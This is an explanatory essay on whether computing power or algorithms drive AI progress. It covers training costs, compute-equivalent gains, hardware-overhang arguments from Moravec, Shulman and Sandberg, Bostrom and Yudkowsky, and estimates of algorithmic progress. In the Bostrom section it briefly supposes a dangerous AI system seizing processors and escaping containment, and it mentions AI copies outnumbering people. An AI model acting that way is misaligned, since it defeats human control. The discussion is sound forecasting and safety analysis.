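# Computing power and algorithms as drivers of advanced AI, and who gains from access to computing

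## What computing power and algorithms contribute to an AI system

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). It is one of three technical inputs to a modern AI system, along with data, the examples from which the system learns, and algorithms, the procedures by which it learns from them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call these inputs the "AI triad" in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and add that combining them takes skilled people. Since about 2010, developers have used far more compute and have also learned to get more out of it. Researchers disagree about how much each change has contributed to the resulting progress, and about whether the firms and countries with the most chips will go on to have the best AI.

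### What a training run does

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units with a number, called a weight, on each connection. The weights determine the network's output for a given input. Developers set them with a training program rather than by hand. The program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer (for a language model, the word that actually came next in the text) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model on smaller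 sets of chosen examples or by rewarding good answers.

A training run is usually measured by how much arithmetic it took, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. The word "compute" can refer to the operations performed or to the chips available to perform them.

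A large training run might take 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that turns such a figure into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, the run needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Ten thousand chips would finish it in 47 days.

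### Training, experiments and use

That sum covers only the run that produces the finished model, and "training compute" normally means the operations in this run. Before that run, researchers use experimental compute to test ideas on models of various sizes, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-prepared final run does.

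Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses to answer users. A single answer takes very little compared with a training run, but a popular product produces a great many answers. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and development. Developers can also use more inference compute to improve answers. They now train "reasoning" systems to work through intermediate steps before answering, which helps these systems solve harder problems but takes more compute per question. Training and inference overlap, because reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards good answers, requires the model to produce a great many attempts.

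Training, experimental and inference compute are worth distinguishing because a shortage of each has different effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate inputs, any one of which could become the bottleneck while the others are ample. A developer short of all three, which the Epoch AI essay *Keeping Up with the GPTs* (2026) calls "compute-poor", finds it harder to train big models, learn which ideas work and serve its users.

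### Measuring better methods in units of compute

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training compute and the amount of training data. Researchers fit it to the results of many training runs. In the usual form, training cannot remove all of the prediction error, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part by about the same fraction.

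This regularity makes compute a convenient yardstick for other improvements. If one team's innovation adds three points on a mathematics test and another's adds two points on a law examination, the gains are not comparable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C uses an innovation, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to perform equally well, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

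One example is Toolformer, a small language model whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore at least 20. On question-answering tests, the larger model it beat had taken only about 7 times as much compute as Toolformer, so the comparison establishes a gain of only at least 7 or so. A compute-equivalent gain applies only to a particular test and a particular family of models, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute.

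Software progress is the fall over time, across the whole field, in the training compute needed for a given capability. Many papers call it algorithmic progress, but an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* (2026) describes that name as a bit of a misnomer, because much of the saving may come from better data. Strictly, algorithmic progress is only the part that comes from better algorithms.

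A developer's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. For example, if a developer has 10^25 FLOP of training compute and its methods become 3 times as efficient each year, its gain after two years is 3 × 3 = 9, and its effective compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP. On the same hardware, it can then train a model that would have taken nine times as much compute with the old methods, or rebuild its old model with a ninth of the original compute. The threefold rate is illustrative; the Epoch essay's best guess is nearer tenfold, with very wide uncertainty.

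If the developer also quadruples its training compute each year, two years bring a factor of 16 from hardware and 9 from software, for a combined factor of 144. Quadrupling is close to the 4.1-fold yearly growth for notable models that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites. Because the hardware and software factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is to count doublings, which gives four from hardware and a little over three from software.

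The division is only as good as the assumption behind it, which is that an efficiency gain is one number that holds at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has this assumption in a simple form. Write F for training compute and let

capability = k × log F + b

If better methods raise b, the line moves up without tilting, and the compute needed falls by the same factor at every level of capability. If they raise the slope k instead, the saving grows with the capability that the developer is aiming for, so a rich developer gains more from the same invention than a poor one. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. If they are right, part of what looks like software progress comes from buying more chips, and the split into doublings no longer means much.

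Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes it harder to separate the contributions of computing power and algorithms. The Epoch essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of its teacher's training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if only the student's own training is counted. But the student could not exist without the teacher, and distillation doesn't produce a model better than the best teacher available, so it helps developers who are catching up much more than those in the lead.

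### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People often conflate three questions about compute: whether it is scarce, what has driven AI progress so far, and who gains from having it. Answering one does not settle the others.

Compute can become cheaper and still be scarce if demand grows faster than the price falls. Suppose that this year's chips perform twice as many operations per dollar as last year's, while customers want four times as many operations. Each operation costs half as much, but the chips are still sold out. OpenAI seems to be in a similar position. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, yet the company has committed to roughly tripling its compute spending in 2026.

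What drove past progress also doesn't show who will benefit next. Even if algorithms produced most of the past decade's gains, chips could still give a developer an advantage. Algorithms are easy to copy, and any number of developers can use the same one at once, whereas a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to the rest. This difference is central to Sastry and colleagues' case for regulating AI through hardware. If every developer soon has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in their hardware. Conversely, even if progress came mostly from compute, latecomers may still benefit once last year's capabilities become cheap enough for them to buy.

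### Two opposed views

One view is that hardware is becoming plentiful and the field now lacks ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He points out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped to start the current era in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any one experiment. On this view, today's stock of chips should be more than enough to find the next idea of that importance. Some theorists go further and expect a "hardware overhang", in which the machines for powerful AI already exist when the missing idea arrives. Sutskever does concede that much more compute helps anyone who wants to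 build the very best system, especially when everybody is using the same methods.

The opposite view is that ideas follow hardware, so whoever has the hardware leads. Its classic text is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in human knowledge of the problem. That helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning, which could use ever more computation, later overtook this approach. On this account, the ideas that succeed are those that the growing supply of hardware has made worth using.

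However, Sutton's argument supports only half of the slogan. He reasons from the falling cost of computation, which does not by itself favour any particular developer. The conclusion that the owner of the hardware leads also requires unequal access and some advantage that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues offer evidence of such an advantage, concluding that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with more compute more than it has benefited smaller ones.

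The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Patel asked Sutskever how a company with 50 ideas and a modest computer would know which of them was the next transformer, given that the transformer itself became the standard only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales. Sutskever accepted that history but denied that proving an idea takes the largest computer in existence. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much compute it takes to recognise a good idea, which could in principle be measured.

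### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can work out by theoretical argument what would follow if hardware ran ahead of software, but not whether it has. Statistical studies of released models combine each model's training compute, capability and release date to estimate how fast software has improved. These studies are weak on counterfactuals. According to the Epoch essay, such data cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its day. Experiments test causes more directly, because researchers change one component and train the model again, but they are small. The largest runs in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues used around 10^18 FLOP, ten million times less than the training run costed above.

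Surveys of researchers and records of company spending provide evidence of what laboratories lack, or believe they lack. Economic models can show what conditions an outcome would require. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, derive how strongly AI would have to speed up its own improvement for progress to accelerate without more hardware or more people, but whether it does so has to be measured. Prices and order backlogs are the most direct evidence of scarcity, though an input can be expensive because it is fashionable rather than useful.

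American export controls on chips have created something close to a natural experiment in what Chinese developers can do with less computing power, though these developers can also learn from what better-equipped rivals publish and sell. Maps of chip ownership and use show who has computing power now, and models of distribution project who will gain as capabilities get cheaper. These projections depend heavily on assumptions about secrecy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models developers with small budgets catching up with the frontier, assumes that every developer shares in the improvements to hardware and algorithms. If the leaders kept their best discoveries to themselves, the others could catch up much more slowly.

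## Theoretical arguments about plentiful hardware and missing insight

### The hardware argument

Long before anyone had data on how fast AI software improves, some researchers forecast human-level AI from the price of computers. Their argument has two premises. The hardware premise is that machines with the processing power of a human brain will become cheap. The software premise is that people will work out how to program these machines within a few decades of their becoming cheap.

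Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put a number on the hardware premise. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robots could already do a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movements, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs took about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

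1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue matched a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check shows only that the estimate is not absurd. Moravec expected home computers to match the brain before 2030, based on the falling price of computing.

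The software premise was hard to reconcile with AI's history, because general computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990 while AI made little progress. Moravec replied that this growth had not reached AI researchers. Their funding shrank and their groups multiplied, so a typical AI program ran at about a million instructions per second in both 1960 and 1990. After that, the power available to each program doubled yearly, and by 1998 programs could read print, recognise speech and drive across country. In his view, AI had lacked computing power rather than ideas. But programs that learned from examples replaced hand-coded ones in the same years, and a historical sketch cannot separate the effect of new methods from that of more computing power.

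Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, is often counted among the hardware forecasters, although he fits the description badly. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, called a general theory of problem solving "the most critical bottleneck" and allowed anything from 1 to 50 years for it. Hardware matters most in what he expected afterwards. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, counting both people and equally capable machines, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

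dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The community grows by the computing capacity that the money buys, and a larger community makes computers cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A so that a purely human community would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once machines join the community, its growth and the fall in computing costs speed each other up, and c becomes infinite within a finite time. If a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, that takes about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down and instead estimated that capacity would grow a hundredfold over the 11 years. Even that estimate assumes that more research always speeds up progress in chips proportionally, and it allows no time for building factories.

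### Why a late arrival would be more sudden

In the best-known reply, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) accept the hardware premise and consider what happens if the software premise fails. They examine a version of the argument that put human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg (2010) explains their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. Both works use "singularity" for a period of runaway growth in machine intelligence, which might begin once AI systems can do AI research.

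Shulman and Sandberg found that better hardware improves AI, but the link is weak in many fields. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. They suspected that AI depends on rare inventions that must come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot do what a thousand people could do in ten years, because each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next.

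They then asked how much hardware would be available when the first human-level AI runs. Their answer depends on what had delayed that AI.

If software is easy and hardware is the constraint, somebody will build human-level AI as soon as any project can afford the machines. The first system will therefore take nearly all the computing power its owners can buy, leaving little for running more copies or faster ones. Any intelligence explosion will then at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware.

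If software is instead the hard part, hardware will pass the level needed for a human-level system and keep improving while researchers look for the missing idea. When they find it, a budget that would once have run one copy of the system will run many at once. For example, if the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware was first sufficient, the price will have halved ten times, and the same budget will run 2^10, or about a thousand, copies.

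People who are optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg added that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. He thought a sudden transition would be dangerous because societies would be unprepared, the first developer would gain a large advantage, and all the competing developers would be tempted to cut corners on safety.

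The argument doesn't establish which case is actual, and it separates the two too sharply. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes hardware and software as substitutes, so that a worse algorithm can reach the same performance with more hardware. If so, no fixed amount of hardware "suffices", and every year of cheaper chips reduces the insight required, which limits how long the software can lag. The transition could also be late but smooth if the missing software is a long series of small improvements rather than one discovery, since developers would use each improvement on the available machines as it came.

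### Hardware overhang

The pessimist's case describes a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Alternatively, the software could come first, while the hardware is still expensive, and powerful AI would stay rare for a while. Earlier, in *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected that if the software proved tricky, machine minds would arrive only after computer hardware had gone well beyond the brain's. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes the consequence that worried later writers: AI systems copied across the existing machines might soon outnumber people.

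A worked example shows how large an overhang could be. The figures are illustrative and describe no particular model. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the machines perform

5 × 10^26 ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second

Suppose also that the finished model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. If the developer then runs the model on the same machines, they can produce about 290 million tokens per second, enough for 29 million copies working at once at 10 tokens per second each.

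This figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that the chips run the model as efficiently as they trained it. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch its weights from memory for each one, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. Each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on. If the chips achieved only a tenth of their training rate, there would be 2.9 million copies. If each copy also had to write out 100 times as much intermediate reasoning to match an expert, the 2.9 million copies would do the work of 29,000 experts.

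Even the reduced figures weaken the reassuring half of Shulman and Sandberg's argument, which assumed that an early human-level AI would use all the capacity of the machines it ran on. Training a neural network takes that much capacity, but running one copy of the finished model takes only a small fraction of it. Many copies can therefore appear as soon as training ends, even if the software arrived as early as possible and no chips had sat idle. Their argument still holds for later growth in the number of copies, which requires more hardware or more efficient software. If the copies were good enough at AI research to make the software more efficient themselves, the result could be what Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop that needs no new chips.

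### Bostrom on whether faster hardware is good news

Shulman and Sandberg wrote about the speed of the transition. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked more broadly whether people should welcome faster hardware progress, and tentatively concluded that they should not.

He first argued that faster computers make machine intelligence easier to build, so it arrives sooner and leaves less time to solve what he called the control problem, which is ensuring that a system much more intelligent than people does what they would want. In his view, earlier arrival would be better only if humanity faced large risks from other sources that a well-designed AI could remove.

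Cheap hardware also lowers the skill needed to build a powerful system, because computing power can partly substitute for good software. It favours brute-force methods, such as generating huge numbers of candidate programs and keeping whichever does best. Bostrom thought the resulting systems would be harder to understand and control.

A hardware overhang would give small projects a better chance of getting there first, because it makes large projects' ability to afford more powerful computers less of an advantage. Bostrom counted this as a possible danger, on the assumption that larger projects are more likely to solve the control problem and to have acceptable aims. An overhang would also make a dangerous system harder to contain, since the system would need to seize fewer processors. However, a faster transition makes it more likely that a single authority will emerge that can settle the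 world's coordination problems, and Bostrom thought this might be worth some added risk.

He reached this verdict from what he called the impersonal point of view, which counts future generations too. He thought faster hardware was probably desirable for people now alive, most of whom would die within a century anyway, because it improves their chance of living to see the benefits.

*Superintelligence 27* reports objections from one reader, Kenzi Amodei. Bostrom had acknowledged that computers helped in other ways, such as through the internet, but suggested that existing hardware was already good enough for most of these purposes. Amodei replied that people in the 1800s or the 1960s might have said the same of their machines, and would have been wrong. She also questioned whether the risks of waiting are as low as Bostrom's argument requires.

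The claim about competitors is the most relevant to who gains from computing power, and whether it holds depends on the kind of overhang. If chips have become cheap while everybody lacks an idea, a small team that finds the idea can afford to use it. If the overhang comes from machines that have just finished training a huge model, the spare capacity belongs to whoever paid for the training, so it doesn't help smaller competitors catch up.

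### General methods or missing ideas

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton agrees with Moravec that falling hardware costs set the pace of progress in AI. He also offers a reason why researchers keep building in human knowledge that faster computers later make unnecessary. Over the few years that a research project lasts, the available computing power looks roughly constant, so building in knowledge is the obvious way to do better. In the speech-recognition competition that the American defence research agency DARPA held in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems programmed with facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Go followed the same pattern as chess 20 years later, except that Go programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

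Search and learning also depend on ideas, such as learning by self-play and the statistical models that won at speech recognition. Sutton favors ideas that improve with more computation over ideas that do not. He argues from a handful of well-known successes, chosen after the fact. They show that computation-heavy methods have won repeatedly, but not how often such methods failed, how long the next victory will take, or whether any current method is general enough to reach human level.

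People who think advanced AI still requires missing insights dispute those points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objects to using hardware trends to predict when AI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) imagines an argument between himself and Moravec, who projects strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky's general complaint is that people sometimes foresee an invention but almost never foresee its date until it is about two years away. Some people predicted nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight, but not for 1945 and 1903. A more specific difficulty is that the brain's processing power is evidence about how much computation the brain's own design uses, and an unknown algorithm might need far more or far less.

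Yudkowsky's portrayal of Moravec is partly invented. The relevant section of Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, is headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Defenders of hardware-based forecasts also reply that computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so anyone who forecasts from inputs should give it the most attention. In the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast that used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, events have borne out most of its disputed assumptions, including the importance of scale, but its central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. This supports Yudkowsky's view that dates are hard to predict, but it offers little support for the view that hardware is irrelevant, since the forecast seems to have predicted advanced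 AI too late.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds a current version of the insight view. He argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that reaching it will take a different design. Even if he is right, hardware may not be plentiful, because the better design might need at least as much computing power as the present one.

Another argument for the insight view is that if computing power held researchers back, they would try not to waste it. In 2018 there was evidence that they wasted a good deal. A Stanford contest called DAWNBench had invited teams to train an image-recognition network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as quickly and cheaply as possible. The first entry took 10 days and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, one of the best entries took 18 minutes and cost $35, and another took 30 minutes and cost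 $14. Much of the gain in speed came from using more and newer chips, but on one unchanged machine the time still fell from 15 hours to 3 within four months. The winners mainly used known tricks that most researchers had not bothered to adopt. Researchers also commonly chose their training settings by trying every combination on a grid, although other methods needed less computing power.

Critics of that inference had several good replies. Part of the fivefold gain on the unchanged machine came from switching to less precise arithmetic, for which the chips had special circuits, so the gain was partly due to hardware. (This does not explain a similar gain on one of Google's chips, from 12.5 hours to under 3.) ImageNet was also by then a small and nearly solved problem. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had taken around ten thousand times as much computation, and developers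 of systems on that scale did seem to try to use less. Researchers who buy more chips instead of writing better code may also be doing so only because chips are cheaper than engineers. Even if they waste computing power, it could still account for most of their progress.

The most useful reply traced the disagreement to how researchers recognise a good idea. Researchers who believe that good ideas are hard to think of but usually work will see today's chips as ample, because progress then depends on insight and a modest computer is enough to confirm it. Those who believe that plausible ideas are easy to list but nearly all fail will always want more computing power, because progress then depends on ruling out the failures, and whoever can run the most experiments will find the good ideas first.

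Extra hardware has some value on either view, but how much it helps also matters. In Moravec's account, chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. If hardware deserves all the credit, each tenfold increase added about 270 points. At that rate, a hundredfold gain in computing power adds only about 540 points, and a method that gained more from each increase would soon overtake the old one, however much was spent on hardware for it. This is a strong reason to look for new ideas, and Sutton could accept it too, provided that the new method also improves with scale.

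### Would a pause build up an overhang?

Some people have also used the overhang argument to support developing AI quickly. They argue that if developers always train the largest systems the world's hardware allows, capabilities will rise in small steps and society can adjust to each, but that if developers stop while chips keep improving, the next system will make up all the lost ground at once. Sandberg similarly considered trying to remove the software limits early, so that a transition comes while hardware is still scarce. He thought this would be very hard, and he also listed the opposite remedy, deliberately slowing hardware progress.

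If a three-year pause held the largest training run at its present size while the number of chips available to a developer doubled each year, the first run after the pause could be 8 times as large. If researchers also kept tripling algorithmic efficiency each year, they would gain another factor of 27, and effective compute would jump 216-fold in a single step. These rates are illustrative, and the pause itself would change them. Companies order chips because they expect to train and sell better models, so a credible pause would cut their orders. Restrictions on large experiments might also slow work on algorithms. A government able to enforce a pause could also make developers resume in small steps. The danger of a sudden jump is greatest when a ban is temporary and covers only large training runs, and developers keep buying chips and improving algorithms in preparation for its end.

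Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a book that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, reject the argument for speed altogether in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. They reply that keeping the world's hardware in constant use does not guarantee small steps, because intelligence may have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual on a human timescale, yet other animals had no chance to adapt to the results. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might discover algorithms or chip designs that soon allowed a thousand better systems to run. They think there is plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city and a human about as much as a large light bulb. They also note that training an AI may need far more hardware than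 running it, in which case every large training run leaves an overhang when it ends, as in the worked example above.

Yudkowsky and Soares also see no reason why small steps, even a rapid succession of more capable systems, would teach anyone how to make AI reliably care about what its developers intended. Nobody knows how to do this, and developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then began building far more computing hardware.

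Altman's conduct is evidence about him rather than about whether an overhang is dangerous. It does show that anyone who fears an overhang has as much reason to slow the building of data centres as to speed up the software, and that a company speeding up both is not acting on that fear. The point about training is stronger because it removes the supposed benefit of racing. A large run leaves spare machines when it ends, whether or not anybody has paused. But a pause would still add to the overhang, since three more years of chip production would mean more copies of a new system on its first day and a larger jump in ability. Whether that is worth accepting depends on what people would do with the three years, and in particular on whether safety research can progress without more advanced systems to study. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that much of this research has to be done in sequence over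 a long time, so it would benefit from more years but not from more chips. Those who favour speed think that researchers learn most from the newest systems.

### Which premises evidence can check

If one instruction counts as roughly one operation, a single Nvidia H800, the chip in the earlier example of training costs, has nearly ten times the computing power that Moravec assigned to the brain. By that measure, hardware reached his estimate about when he predicted it would. The H800 is not a home computer, but developers can rent one for a few dollars an hour.

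The same comparison exposes a weakness in his argument. A machine with exactly the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain would need about 3,000 years to perform the 10^25 FLOP of a large training run. He foresaw that big computers would do the learning and smaller ones would then run copies of the result, but he imagined the big computers as perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the small ones. The machines in the overhang example are more than 500,000 times as powerful as his estimate for the brain. For neural networks, the scarce resource turned out to be computing power for training, and estimates of the brain's running speed are little help in predicting how much training requires.

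Researchers can now test other premises. They can compare models of different dates to see how much less computation a given ability takes, and retrain old and new designs at several scales to see whether the new ones are better only on large machines. If so, hardware is less likely to sit idle for long while researchers look for an insight, because they would need the hardware to find it. Testing the same idea at small and large scale can also help show whether a modest computer is enough to recognise a good one. Surveys of laboratories can show whether researchers are short of ideas or of chips, and therefore whether Shulman and Sandberg were right about inventions that must come one at a time. Prices can help show whether buyers are competing for every new chip. If they are, the present does not match the overhang described in 2010, in which cheap machines are available before the program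 to run on them. A sudden abundance of computing power would then have to come from the end of a training run or from a sharp fall in the computation that each task needs.

Two premises are much harder to test in advance. Past trends cannot rule out a threshold in intelligence that no system has yet crossed. Bostrom's assumption that large projects take more care than small ones depends on how particular organisations will behave under pressure, which may change with the people who run them.

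## Statistical studies of how past models improved

### Two ways to measure software progress

The most direct way to measure software progress is to track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a chosen test score. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. According to Epoch AI, they rebuilt 15 published networks and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

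The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the benchmark score used to compare models. Early models could reach an easy score with modest compute, so better algorithms could save little. They might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, so a later model that reaches it seems to have saved an enormous amount. Epoch AI calculated that in image recognition, choosing a hard score instead of an easy one could change the estimated rate about tenfold.

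The other method, regression, fits one equation relating performance to compute and release date across all the models in a dataset. Epoch AI applied it to about a hundred image-recognition models and estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. It attributed roughly 45% of the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

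Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) applied regression to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They measured performance by the loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word, and began with a scaling law:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the release date, so that a 2022 model behaves as if it were larger and had read more text than a 2018 model of the same actual size. The growth rate of those factors measures software progress.

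*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months. Epoch AI later used newer data to recalculate the 95% interval as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and an estimate based on the price of using open models gave about threefold, though it measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

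### Newer estimates

Most tests become too easy within a year or two, which makes it difficult to compare models over longer periods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and a different group of colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends only on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty.

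They then used the equation described earlier, capability = k × log F + b, in which F is training compute and b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. Only three families of Meta's Llama models qualified, with four models in each, and the average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute was

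e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very sensitive to k, ranging from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year on much the same data. Taking k from the Llama 2 models alone gives fourfold a year, and taking it from the Llama 3.1 models gives twentyfold. The 95% intervals for the three model families run from 1-fold to 50-fold. When the team took k from all the models with known compute, the rate dropped to between 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a slope fitted to all of them includes some of the gain from better methods. A regression on compute and release date together gave twentyfold, with an interval of 7 to 40. The fixed-score method gave a median of tenfold, with rates between 2-fold and 400-fold at different levels of capability.

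Aaron Scher applied the fixed-score method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He took scores at five-point intervals on an index that averages ten tests, and fitted a line through the successive record-holders at each score. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. His overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

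The rates for single scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Scher explains how such high rates can arise. Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute, was the first model to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, although no company's algorithms had improved tenfold in that week. A more reliable comparison is between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released 7.5 months apart. The later one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year.

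Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, accounted for most of Scher's result. Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah also objected that developers increasingly train for the tests, that test questions leak into training data, and that recent models do well partly by using more inference compute, which the method doesn't account for. He still agreed that threefold was too low.

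Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly anyone can reproduce an existing capability. Followers know the goal is reachable and can often train on the leader's outputs, so catch-up can be faster than improvement in methods at the frontier. Scher's figure is therefore more useful for predicting when a small developer will match last year's best model than for predicting how capable next year's best model will be.

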